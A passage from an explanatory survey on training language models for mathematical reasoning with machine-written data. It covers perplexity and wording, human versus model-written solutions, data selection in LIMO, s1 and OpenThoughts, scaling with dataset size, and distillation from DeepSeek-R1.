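The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is e raised to a model's average loss per token. The "x = 7" example had a loss of 1.02 over three tokens, or 0.34 per token, which gives a perplexity of about 1.41. If the student had given every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Yu, Jiang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B had much lower perplexity on MetaMathQA than on the human GSM8K solutions. They speculated that simple, easily learned text better brings out what a model learned in pre-training, but did not test this.

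Ren, Wu and Liu tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4 and Claude answer each question and then paraphrase the answer. They sorted the versions into a low-perplexity and a high-perplexity set for each student model. The two sets should contain the same mathematics. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K after training on GPT-4's low-perplexity versions and 54.7% after training on the high-perplexity ones. On algebra, it scored 30.3% and 23.1%. Across both teachers, both students and both mathematics tests, the low-perplexity set produced the higher score in all eight comparisons. This is the cleanest evidence that wording matters, although a high-perplexity paraphrase may also be a clumsy one.

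In another experiment, Mistral replaced the stronger teacher and rewrote the human GSM8K solutions itself, using two of its own correct answers as a style guide. Only 73.7% of the rewritten solutions passed an answer check, but training on those gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full human set. On algebra, only 24% passed, but training on those roughly 240 solutions gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. Mistral learned more from the human solutions after rewriting them in its own words, even though no stronger model had added anything.

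Extra detail explains much less of GPT-4's advantage. Its solutions to the algebra problems are about twice as long as the human ones, with an average of 329 tokens against 162. To find the distance between (0, 15) and (8, 0), the human solution puts the numbers straight into the distance formula, then notes that 8, 15 and 17 are the sides of a right triangle. GPT-4 states the Pythagorean theorem, writes out the general formula and substitutes the numbers line by line. Asking for still more steps did not raise scores. When Ren, Wu and Liu asked GPT-4 for explicit step-by-step solutions, the average length rose to 452 tokens and Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. With GPT-4o as the teacher, Ren, Chen and Liu found almost no difference, with scores of 31.4% for step-by-step solutions and 32.4% for ordinary ones.

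Another 2024 experiment supports the same conclusion. A student model attempted each problem, and GPT-4 corrected the attempt while changing as little as possible. After training on its own corrected attempts, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra, close to the 59.7% and 30.2% it scored after training on GPT-4's solutions. The corrected attempts averaged 134 tokens across five tasks, compared with 165 for GPT-4's solutions. They kept the student's method as well as its wording, which may be why training on them worked better than training on human solutions that a model had only reworded.

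Familiar solutions do not always make good training data, though. In *Shape of Thought*, Gemma-2-2B's loss before fine-tuning was 0.59 on the nonsense solutions, close to the 0.57 on correct-answer solutions from the same Gemma teacher and well below the 0.86 on human-written ones. Yet fine-tuning on the nonsense gave by far the lowest score.

Perplexity is also a rough measure. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma paraphrase the human MATH solutions, perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised scores from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which did better with the paraphrases than with any other data they tried. Such a small change in perplexity seems unlikely to account for a seven-point gain. In the example they print, the paraphrase ends with a standard "Final Answer" line that the human solution lacks,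 so part of the gain may come from learning a consistent format.

Ren, Chen and Liu report cases where selecting data by low perplexity leads to the wrong choice. Mistral had lower perplexity on Claude's GSM8K solutions (1.96) than on GPT-4o's step-by-step ones (2.09), but scored 62.7% after training on GPT-4o's and only 59.2% after training on Claude's. On two commonsense tests, answers that GPT-4o had deliberately padded with repetition had lower perplexity than its normal answers, although Mistral would hardly ever write that way.

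An alternative, self-aligned perplexity, first has the student model solve a different problem. That solution is put in the prompt as an example of style before the perplexity of the candidate text is measured, so text that is fluent but unlike the student's own writing now scores worse. On the GSM8K example, the step-by-step solutions correctly get the better, lower score, 2.26 against 2.45. The measure is still only a moderate guide. On tasks where the choice of data mattered, its ranking of the options had an average correlation of about 0.42 with how well they worked, where 1 would be a perfect match.

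None of these experiments isolates a single factor. A model that rewords a solution may also fill a gap in the argument, and asking for more steps also changes the style. Yu, Guo and colleagues likewise argue that many conclusions in research on reasoning data are correlational and may have other causes. Wording is the best-supported explanation so far, but the reworded human solutions still fell well short of GPT-4o's own.

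### Would better human solutions win?

The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH are terse because they were written for people, who can fill in the gaps. The better results from training on GPT-4's solutions therefore show only that this terse style is poor training data, since a patient expert could write solutions that include more of the steps.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and machine-written solutions to 50 competition problems as training data. They asked former contest solvers to record their thinking in as much detail as possible, without imitating the style of reasoning models, which produced solutions averaging about 3,000 tokens. For comparison, they took one correct solution of similar length to each problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long reasoning traces. They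 fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 problems from the AIME and another American contest.

The student solved 5.5% of the test problems after training on the human solutions and 19.3% after training on QwQ's. Du and colleagues then had the volunteers revise the human solutions three times by adding headings such as "But wait...", working through simple cases first, and putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. The student did worse with every revision than with the first version, scoring between 3.9% and 5.0%. When a Qwen model edited the last version, the student's score rose from 4.5% to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions Qwen was given.

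Length and visible thinking were evidently not enough. Du and colleagues suspect that the student struggled because several people wrote the solutions, each in their own style. The scores give this some support. The student trained on the first human version got 15.2% right with a majority vote over 64 attempts, almost three times its score on single attempts. It could find a fair number of the answers but did not produce them reliably.

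The comparison slightly favored QwQ. It had 512 attempts at each problem, and it comes from the same Qwen family as the student, which should make its traces closer to the student's own output. The fifty human solutions were written by many people, which made it hard for the student to learn a consistent style. A larger set by a single author would be a fairer test. Du and colleagues still think that carefully written human solutions could work as well as QwQ's.

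## Does it help when people select or check the data?

Choosing the right problems can raise a student model's score by ten points or more, but models have done most of the choosing. The best evidence that people help comes from an earlier stage, when they write hard problems. Checking solutions has brought little measurable gain, although the tests so far used automatic checks rather than human readers.

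If a dataset is described as human-curated, people may have written its problems, written solutions that a model then reformatted, chosen which examples to include, or checked the answers.

### Human problems and reformatted solutions

NuminaMath (2024) is the best-known large dataset with human-written problems and solutions. It has about 860,000 problems, from Chinese school exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad questions. GPT-4o mainly reformatted the existing solutions into a consistent step-by-step style.

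Training on NuminaMath's own solutions lowers the scores of recent models, but Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, got good results using only its problems. They tested about twenty sources of mathematics problems, taking 31,600 problems from each and repeating some if there were too few. DeepSeek-R1 wrote new solutions to all of them, even where old ones existed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores on AIME 2024, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set.

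Fine-tuning on NuminaMath's human-written problems gave an average score of 58.5%, about the same as the 58.8% from the best source, a set of machine-written problems. The worst source gave 38.6%, about twenty points below the best, even though the teacher, student and number of examples were the same.

Human-written problems still matter as seeds for machine-written ones. MetaMath's problems, which come from GSM8K and MATH, led to a score of 48.4%. A similar set made from NuminaMath reached 56.3%, probably because competition problems are harder. Big-Math, which Albalak and colleagues filtered carefully for checkable answers, fell in between at 53.2%. It includes many grade-school problems, and checkable answers don't make easy problems more useful.

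### Training on about a thousand examples

Two projects from 2025 strongly supported selecting the data. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 817 examples. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500.

They started with tens of millions of problems, including NuminaMath and past AIME contests. First they removed the problems that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. Then they kept only those that R1 and other strong reasoning models often failed to solve, and sampled from these to cover different areas of mathematics.

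The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts, R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and versions of the student's own base model. After an answer filter removed some of them, the team read the rest together and noted what the good ones had in common, such as frequent checking and more detail at the difficult steps. They turned these observations into rules and used a language model to help apply them, so models did most of the sorting.

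The other project, s1, selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 using measures of difficulty, diversity and quality. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning. Guha and colleagues report scores of 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH500 for the 32B model trained on these examples.

The s1 team also tried simpler ways of picking 1,000 examples, either at random, by the longest reasoning traces, or by diversity alone. Models trained on these sets did about 30% worse on AIME 2024 on average. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap is about five problems if the 30% is relative and nine if it means percentage points. Training on all 59,000 examples took much more compute but brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000.

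Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions written by R1. One set had easy MATH problems, one had harder MATH problems, and one had problems picked at random from past AIME contests. The student trained on the AIME set did best, with 51.5% on AIME 2024 and 91.2% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues attribute a 16% improvement on AIME to the choice of problems alone.

This result weakens the case for LIMO's more elaborate selection. Training on 500 random AIME problems with R1's solutions raised the student's score from 16.5% to 51.5%, a gain of 35 points compared with LIMO's 41. Filtering tens of millions of problems and reading the solutions added at most another 5.6 points, or less than two problems on that test.

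Ye and colleagues also graded solutions to 500 of their problems on a five-level scale and trained a student model on each level. The student trained on the top level scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the bottom level. But bottom-level solutions mostly listed basic steps, while top-level ones explained each step and checked their own work, so the levels differ in length and style as well as quality, and quite possibly in source.

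### Did the base model already have the ability?

Ye and colleagues argue that 817 examples are too few to teach a model competition mathematics, so it must have learned the mathematics in pre-training. They think the examples only show it how to use that knowledge, by reasoning at length and checking its work. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from s1 that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

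There is good evidence that a model can have an ability it doesn't use. Guha and colleagues tested an 8B NVIDIA Nemotron model whose reasoning can be turned on or off in the prompt. The same weights scored 61.3% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 4.0% with it off. NVIDIA had trained this model to reason, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary base model can do, but it does show that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

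The claim depends heavily on the base model. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, both lower than Qwen2.5's scores before this training. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code. This fits their theory, but it also means that the total amount of mathematical training was not small, because most of it happened before fine-tuning. The comparison also doesn't prove that Qwen2.5 already had the ability, since a model that knows more mathematics may also learn new methods from fewer examples.

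The comparisons with larger datasets are open to doubt. *LIMO* reports that a student trained on OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier dataset that Guha and colleagues built with R1 as the teacher, averages 70.4% on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500, while the LIMO model, trained on 817 examples, averages 81.3%. But when Guha and colleagues trained their own 32B model on OpenThoughts-114k, it averaged 83.7% on the same tests. By that measurement, the large dataset did at least as well as the 817 examples.

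Part of the disagreement may come from grading. Guha and colleagues graded one model's MATH500 answers with two programs for extracting the final answer, and the model scored 84.4% with one and 89.0% with the other. Another model scored 55.0% and 82.2%. Grading choices like this could account for all of a ten-point gap between two teams' results.

Small tests add more uncertainty. If the 30 AIME problems are a random sample of similar problems, a score of 57% has a standard error of up to

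√(0.57 × 0.43 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem, which reduces the luck in the attempts but not the luck in which problems the contest happened to include. On the next year's contest, according to the project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the model scored 44.6%. That contest may simply have been harder, since other models dropped too.

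Later students trained on far more data have also outscored LIMO. OpenThinker3-7B, which Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. It has less than a quarter of LIMO's parameters but trained on almost 1,500 times as many examples. The teacher was also different, so the higher scores can't be credited to data size alone, but a thousand examples were evidently not enough to bring out everything a student could do.

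### Which choices mattered in OpenThoughts

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the process at a time and carrying a strong option forward to the next. Each training set had 31,600 examples unless noted, and the student was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the average scores on the same three mathematics tests:

| Step | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Problem source | Best source | 58.8% |
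| | Worst source | 38.6% |
| Mixing sources | Best source alone | 60.1% |
| | Best two mixed | 55.9% |
| | Best sixteen mixed | 50.3% |
| Choosing problems | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 66.0% |
| | Rated hardest by GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% |
| | Random | 56.6% |
| Solutions per problem, exact duplicates removed | One | 66.0% |
| | Four | 62.6% |
| | Sixteen | 63.6% |
| Checking solutions | No check, twice as many examples | 65.6% |
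| | No check, random half | 64.8% |
| | Majority answer only | 62.3% |
| | Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 61.4% |

The best source appears twice, at 58.8% and 60.1%, apparently from separate runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

The choice of source had the largest effect. Mixing in more sources lowered the score, which goes against the usual advice to make training data as varied as possible. This was probably because every source after the first was a little worse, and the added variety did not make up for it.

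Automatically selecting problems within the best source added another nine points over random choice. GPT-4.1-mini answered each problem, and the team kept the problems with the longest answers. This worked much better than asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty. A long answer may be a better sign of difficulty than a rating, or the benefit may come from length itself, because problems that need long answers also get long solutions from the teacher. Yu, Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the length of the reasoning mattered more than the difficulty of the problem.

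The method can fail badly. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4o-mini in the same filter led to a score of 10.2%. The GPT-4o-mini version worked normally on code and science problems, so the low score looks more like the result of a broken run or a batch of degenerate problems than a real difference between the two models.

The number of solutions per problem made less difference. A student trained on sixteen solutions to each of about 2,000 problems scored only 2.4 points lower than a student trained on one solution to each of 31,600 problems. The team chose sixteen for the final dataset because they could then make a much larger set from the same problems.

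### Does checking the solutions help?

None of the answer checks beat choosing half the examples at random. Keeping only the solutions that GPT-4o-mini judged correct lowered the score by 3.4 points. GPT-4o-mini probably made many mistakes in judging R1's long solutions to hard problems, and rejecting doubtful solutions also tends to remove the hardest problems. The result fits the earlier finding that students learn well from solutions with slips in them, which means that a wrong answer does them little harm.

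The results may differ for larger students. Guha and colleagues compared versions of OpenThoughts-114k with and without checking. The 7B student scored 62.0% with checked solutions and 64.6% with unchecked ones, while the 32B student scored 83.7% and 81.4%. Both gaps could be due to chance, but a stronger student could plausibly gain more from correct solutions, since it has already learned most of what it can from flawed ones.

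A strict check can also throw away useful data. The team's checks on OpenThoughts-114k included a language model that compared answers and a rule-based program that kept only 83,000 examples. With the same grading program, the student scored 89.0% on MATH500 after training on the full set and 82.2% after training on the 83,000 examples. Removing proof problems, which have no final number to compare, lowered the average mathematics score from 62.0% to 60.4%.

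All of these checks were automatic. A mathematician reading each solution would catch errors that GPT-4o-mini misses, but the experiments give little reason to expect that this would improve small student models much. Human checking is easier to justify for test sets, where an error in the answer key causes every model that solves the problem correctly to be marked wrong.

### Selection guided by the teacher's or student's results

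DART-Math (2024) gave its teacher, a 7B open model from DeepSeek, more attempts at harder problems to make up for those that an answer filter loses. Sampling continued until the harder problems had at least as many correct solutions as the easy ones. This takes a lot of sampling, since a teacher that solves a problem 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts per correct solution on average, while one that solves it 2% of the time needs 50.

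Researchers still disagree about how hard the problems should be. LIMO and s1 favored the hardest they could find, but Yu, Guo and colleagues describe newer methods that remove problems far too hard for the student and focus on moderately difficult ones. Both approaches could be right, since LIMO and s1 trained strong 32B students and a weak student may learn nothing from a problem that R1 often fails to solve. Some other methods in their survey select, from several teacher solutions, the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. Others check the final answer and also score each step for relevance and coherence.

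The student can also guide the selection directly. Kessler and colleagues had GPT-4o write new problems from the seeds on which the student was most uncertain. They measured uncertainty as the student's average loss per token on its own answer to a problem, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. A high score means that the student repeatedly chose among tokens that had almost equal probabilities. The method needs neither an answer key nor a second model, unlike earlier methods that chose the problems the student got wrong. Kessler and colleagues did have an answer key, but using the student's loss on the correct answer worked less well than using its loss on its own answer.

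Across four tests, two of them in mathematics, choosing seed problems at random took 33% to 100% more generated examples to match the best selection method. Two methods meant to keep the problems varied did little better than random selection. Selecting problems using a separate model's scores for the student model's answers did worse than random selection on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, partly because the scoring model scored long answers higher.

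New problems resembled their seeds in difficulty only on average. The student model's uncertainty about one seed only weakly predicted its uncertainty about the problem made from it, but the relationship was strong across whole sets.

None of this measures what human judgement adds to selection. Guha et al. and Kessler et al. tested only automatic methods, while LIMO mixed human and machine judgement. The closest thing to a test of purely human selection may be the 500 random AIME problems, which Ye et al. did not filter further. The people who set the contest had already written and chosen each problem to be hard and to have a single answer that is easy to check.

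## How far do the gains go as data and reasoning length grow?

Training on more short solutions kept raising students' scores on MATH, up to 14 million examples, as long as the new data included new problems. But even students trained on the largest of these datasets solved only about 10% of AIME problems. Within two years, students trained on fewer examples with long reasoning traces solved almost 90% of AIME 2024, although they also started from better base models.

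### More solutions or more problems?

Extra solutions to the same problems stop helping early. Adding more of them to MetaMath's set of 80,000 raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. To see why new kinds of question helped more, Yu and colleagues converted each item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far the new items were from their nearest neighbors in the existing data. The extra solutions were very close. Rephrased problems were further away and raised accuracy by 0.4 points, while the two kinds of backward question were further still and raised it by 2.3 and 2.6. Distance and accuracy gain had a correlation of 0.97 across the four kinds of data, though four is a very small sample. Adding about 47,000 solutions from an older dataset, RFT, to MetaMathQA even lowered the score.

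In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of different MATH problems while keeping the training set at 256,000 solutions, all written by Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Going from 1,000 problems to 6,500 raised the student's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though the number of solutions per problem fell from 256 to about 39. Guha and colleagues later found a much smaller loss from repeating problems, 2.4 points, when the solutions were long traces from R1. A long trace may contain enough different attempts that a second trace on the same problem still adds something.

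### What each doubling added

The gains lasted much longer with new problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, had GPT-4 Turbo write a new problem from an existing one, check it by trying to solve it, and then write a solution. They called the resulting models Xwin-Math. The new problems were almost as useful as the same number of real ones. LLaMA-2-7B scored 49.5% on GSM8K after training on 7,500 new problems, compared with 50.2% after training on the real training set.

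They then scaled up to 960,000 items for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, and the scores reached 82.6% and 40.6%. As the data grew, the gain from each doubling shrank on GSM8K, the easier test, but rose on MATH. On GSM8K, the first three doublings, from 940 items to 7,500, added almost eight points each on average, and the next seven added 4.7 each. On MATH, the first three added only 1.3 points each, and the next six added about 5.5.

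A simple model of multi-step problems explains much of this. Li and colleagues assumed that a student gets each step right with the same probability a, so that it solves a problem with s steps with probability

aˢ

From the GSM8K results, they estimated a at 78.9% after training on 7,500 items, 89.7% after 120,000 and 94.2% after 960,000. By this formula, the chance of solving a two-step problem rises from 62% with the smallest dataset to 89% with the largest, while the chance for an eight-step problem rises from 15% to 62%. The same improvement per step takes more data to show up on long problems, but then raises accuracy more.

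Accuracy on the longest problems improved less than the formula predicts. Li and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few complex problems. When they raised the share of problems with long solutions, accuracy on complex problems rose and accuracy on simple ones hardly changed. They also found that calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors, and that more data mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts.

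Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Math*, went further, to 2.5 million items written mainly by GPT-4. These are MATH scores for three base models with seven billion parameters, where each dataset is six times as large as the one before:

| Base model | 60,000 items | 360,000 items | 2.16 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15.2% | 29.4% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.8% | 39.7% | 49.1% |
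| DeepSeekMath-7B | 39.9% | 43.7% | 48.6% |

Per doubling of the data, LLaMA gained 5.5 points in the first interval and 6.3 in the second, Mistral gained 4.6 and then 3.6, and DeepSeekMath gained 1.5 and then 1.9. Only Mistral's gains shrank, although Zeng and colleagues write that performance began to level off at this stage. The gains differed more between base models than between intervals. DeepSeekMath had already trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, which put it 25 points ahead of LLaMA at 60,000 items, but its lead shrank to three points at 2.16 million. That earlier training had apparently given DeepSeekMath much of what LLaMA gained from the GPT-4 data.

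Part of the growth in the table may come from overlap between the training data and the test. Zeng and colleagues had removed any training item that shared a run of 30 words or symbols with a test problem. When they tightened the limit to 10, the filter removed another 60,000 items, under 3% of the data, and the students' MATH scores fell by between 8 and 12 points. The cause is unclear. Zeng and colleagues say that the strict filter mostly removes harmless items, such as those that share the phrase "Let x and y be nonzero real numbers such that". Removing near-copies of test problems would explain such a large drop better. But LLaMA and Mistral did worse after training on only the 60,000 removed items than on 60,000 random ones, which would be strange if the removed items included near-copies of test problems.

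Quantity also seemed to matter more than correctness. GPT-4 solved only about half of MATH, so Zeng and colleagues estimated that about half of their items contained errors. They trained a model to pick out correct solutions and used it to select a million items, about 80% of them correct. Mistral scored 43.0% on MATH after training on these and 44.6% after training on a million chosen at random, probably because the selected problems were easier. Toshniwal and colleagues found that deliberately including up to 20% wrong solutions did little or no harm once the training set had at least 256,000 items.

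The full OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset has 14 million solutions to about 607,000 problems, nearly all of them newly written based on the MATH and GSM8K training sets. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on MATH after training on the full dataset, compared with 51.9% for Meta's own instruction-trained version of the model. The score was still rising as the training data grew from five million to 14 million solutions.

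### Which problems improved

MATH's five difficulty levels show where the extra data helped. These are Mistral-7B's scores with different amounts of Skywork data, next to GPT-4-Turbo's:

| Training data | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 items | 38.0% | 25.2% | 15.1% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 80.6% | 63.3% | 53.1% | 38.5% | 19.2% |
| 2.1 million | 80.8% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 41.5% | 21.5% |
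| 2.1 million plus 400,000 hard ones | 83.5% | 67.6% | 60.7% | 44.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.8% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 52.9% | 34.1% |

Scores on the easiest problems levelled off first. With one million training items, Mistral was within about two points of GPT-4-Turbo on level 1. Doubling the data added almost nothing at that level, but two or three points at every other level. The 400,000 hard items then raised its scores on levels 3 to 5 more than the previous 1.1 million ordinary items had. The other two student models also improved on levels 3 and 4, but their level 5 scores fell slightly.

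The 8B student trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 beat Meta's instruction-trained version by 6 points on level 1 and by 16 to 19 points on each of the harder levels. On AIME 2024, however, it solved three of the 30 problems and Meta's version solved two. The 70B student, trained on five million of the dataset's items, solved four, while Meta's 70B version solved six.

Wordier solutions of the same kind did not help either. Toshniwal and colleagues compared Llama's usual format, which has a heading for every step and averages 331 tokens, with a plainer one that averages 237. The student scored 40.6% on held-out MATH problems after training on the usual format and 44.5% after training on the plainer one.

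### What long reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then used its long traces to teach smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning on the students themselves. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the scores:

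| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% |

The smallest student in the table solved more than half the problems in a contest where a 70B student from 2024 had solved four. On MATH500, all of these models score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes them. On AIME, increasing the student's size from 7B to 14B added 14 points, but increasing it from 14B to 32B added only three.

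The formula for multi-step problems suggests why the longer format helps. A short solution usually fails after one wrong step, but in a long trace the student can go back and correct a mistake. Suppose the student gets each step right 94.2% of the time, as the largest Xwin-Math student did on GSM8K. Its chance of solving a twenty-step problem is then 30%. If it also catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 97.1% and its chance of success to 56%. Real traces are more complicated, since a student can also replace a correct step with a wrong one.

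*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares distillation with applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. Starting from the same 32B base model, the distilled student scored 25.6 points higher on AIME 2024. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that the gap averaged 13 points across mathematics, science and coding tests (71.55% against 58.45%). But when Mistral ran a similar comparison on a 24B model, distillation won by less than two points (60.71% against 58.91%). The size of the advantage evidently depends on how well a team does the reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-R1 comparison also leaves out the large-scale reinforcement learning needed to train the teacher, R1.

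How many traces a student needs depends on its size and on the test. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models trained on the 1,000 examples of s1 with DeepSeek's own students:

| Student size | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, DeepSeek's student | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.6% | 81.8% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| 7B | 74.0% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
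| 14B | 79.4% | 90.4% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| 32B | 87.0% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 83.3% |

On MATH, a thousand examples bring the 32B student within five points of its fully trained counterpart but leave the 1.5B student almost 40 points behind. On AIME, a thousand examples are not enough at any model size. The students also differ in more than the amount of data, since Gemini wrote the s1 traces and DeepSeek's 7B student started from a base model specialized in mathematics. The AIME scores are noisy too, and DeepSeek's 1.5B student probably scores higher than its 7B student by luck.

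### Stronger recipes in 2025 and 2026

Many teams copied DeepSeek's method and published their data. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, list fourteen such projects, among them NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning. They also compare their own student, DASD-4B-Thinking, with other models that have public training data:

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
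|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| AM-Thinking-v1, 32B | 2.9 million, then reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 74.4% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 30 million | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 448,000 | 88.5% | 83.3% |

DASD-4B-Thinking, the best student in the table, is also the smallest and was trained on the least data. Its teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A good part of its performance comes from its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored 47.4% on AIME 2025 before this training. Qwen's own reasoning version of that model scores 81.3%, only two points below DASD-4B-Thinking.

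Yan and colleagues also found that doubling the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 randomly sampled mathematics solutions added nothing on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025. Changing which solutions the student trained on, and in what order, raised scores more. They varied the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A low temperature gives similar, predictable solutions that are easy to learn, and a higher one gives more varied solutions. Training on 50,000 low-temperature solutions and then on 50,000 varied ones gave 85.2% on AIME 2024 and 81.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 83.1% and 78.9% for 100,000 varied ones.

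They got a similar gain by preferring solutions with many sentences to which the teacher assigns high probability and the student low probability. Training on 50,000 solutions chosen this way gave slightly better results (85.0% and 79.2%) than training on 100,000 chosen at random. This seems to contradict the finding that students learn best from familiar wording. Nobody has tested an explanation directly, but the two findings could both hold if the unfamiliar sentences in a long trace contain steps that the student would not have generated, whereas an unfamiliar paraphrase only rewords the same content.

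The last stage of their training used solutions written partly by the student, because the student had learned from the teacher's text but had to continue from its own when solving problems. The student started each solution, and the teacher took over from a random point in the second half. Training on 12,700 of these solutions added 0.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on AIME 2025, too little to distinguish from chance.

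A larger student scored higher after training on the same data. After only the first stage, with 105,000 examples, the 4B student scored 74.0% on AIME 2025. A 30B student trained on the same examples scored 86.7%, though it may also have scored higher before training.

### Where do the gains stop?

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt to find a ceiling on the gains. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four levels by how well six models did on them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different amounts of R1's correct solutions.

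Before training, the model tested by Sun and colleagues solved the easy problems more than half the time. It averaged about 10% on the medium ones and never solved half of them. After training on roughly 1,000 R1 traces, it solved medium problems about 90% of the time. It needed at least 500 traces, and the shortest traces did not work as well. Traces about one area of mathematics worked about as well as a mixture, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working, since calculus solutions would teach it little about counting problems. Careful selection of a small set gained only about a point over random choice, which goes against what LIMO and s1 reported.

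Accuracy on hard problems improved much more slowly. Student models trained on about a thousand traces solved them 25% of the time. Each doubling of the dataset then added roughly the same number of percentage points, until accuracy levelled off near 65%. The results for the largest datasets came from two OpenThinker models, trained from the same starting model on 114,000 and about a million traces.

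In one of the hard problems, a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle, and the student has to find the length of a certain chord. Sun and colleagues split the solution into four parts and tested each one separately. The LIMO model solved the first three parts at least 87.5% of the time and the last 25% of the time. Multiplying its success rates on the four parts predicts 19% for the whole problem, and it solved the problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, which had extensive reinforcement learning, solved the last part 87.5% of the time and the whole problem 75% of the time. Given several attempts at each problem, students with little training data could solve about as many of the 30 problems as R1, but much less reliably.

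The extremely hard problems need an unusual idea or strong geometric intuition, and all the models in the study struggled with them. More traces did not help. On the hard level, however, QwQ-32B and a model that could run Python code scored above 65%, so Sun and colleagues saw the plateau as a limit of SFT.

That conclusion now looks too strong. The difficulty levels are based on how models had scored, so some of the difference between levels follows from the definition, and each level has only a handful of the 30 problems. DASD-4B-Thinking averages 88.5% on the same contest, missing about three and a half problems. That is hard to reconcile with both a 65% plateau on hard problems and a whole level of unsolved ones. The contest had been public for some time by then, so DASD's base model may have seen the problems. Still, the 2025 plateau probably had more to do with the teacher and the starting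 model than with SFT in general.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula that predicts how good a student model will be from the total computing budget and how the developer divides it between teacher and student. Training a better teacher takes more computing power, which leaves less for the student.

If the teacher already exists or will teach many students, distillation beats ordinary pre-training up to a certain amount of computing power, which is greater for larger students. Beyond that amount, the student does at least as well by learning from ordinary data. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it is better to use all the computing power to train the student directly.

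These results concern pre-training, so the numbers do not carry over to fine-tuning on mathematics solutions. The reasoning does apply to DeepSeek, which had R1 anyway and could use it to teach a whole family of student models. It also shows that any cost advantage of distillation over reinforcement learning depends on whether the cost of training the teacher is counted.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

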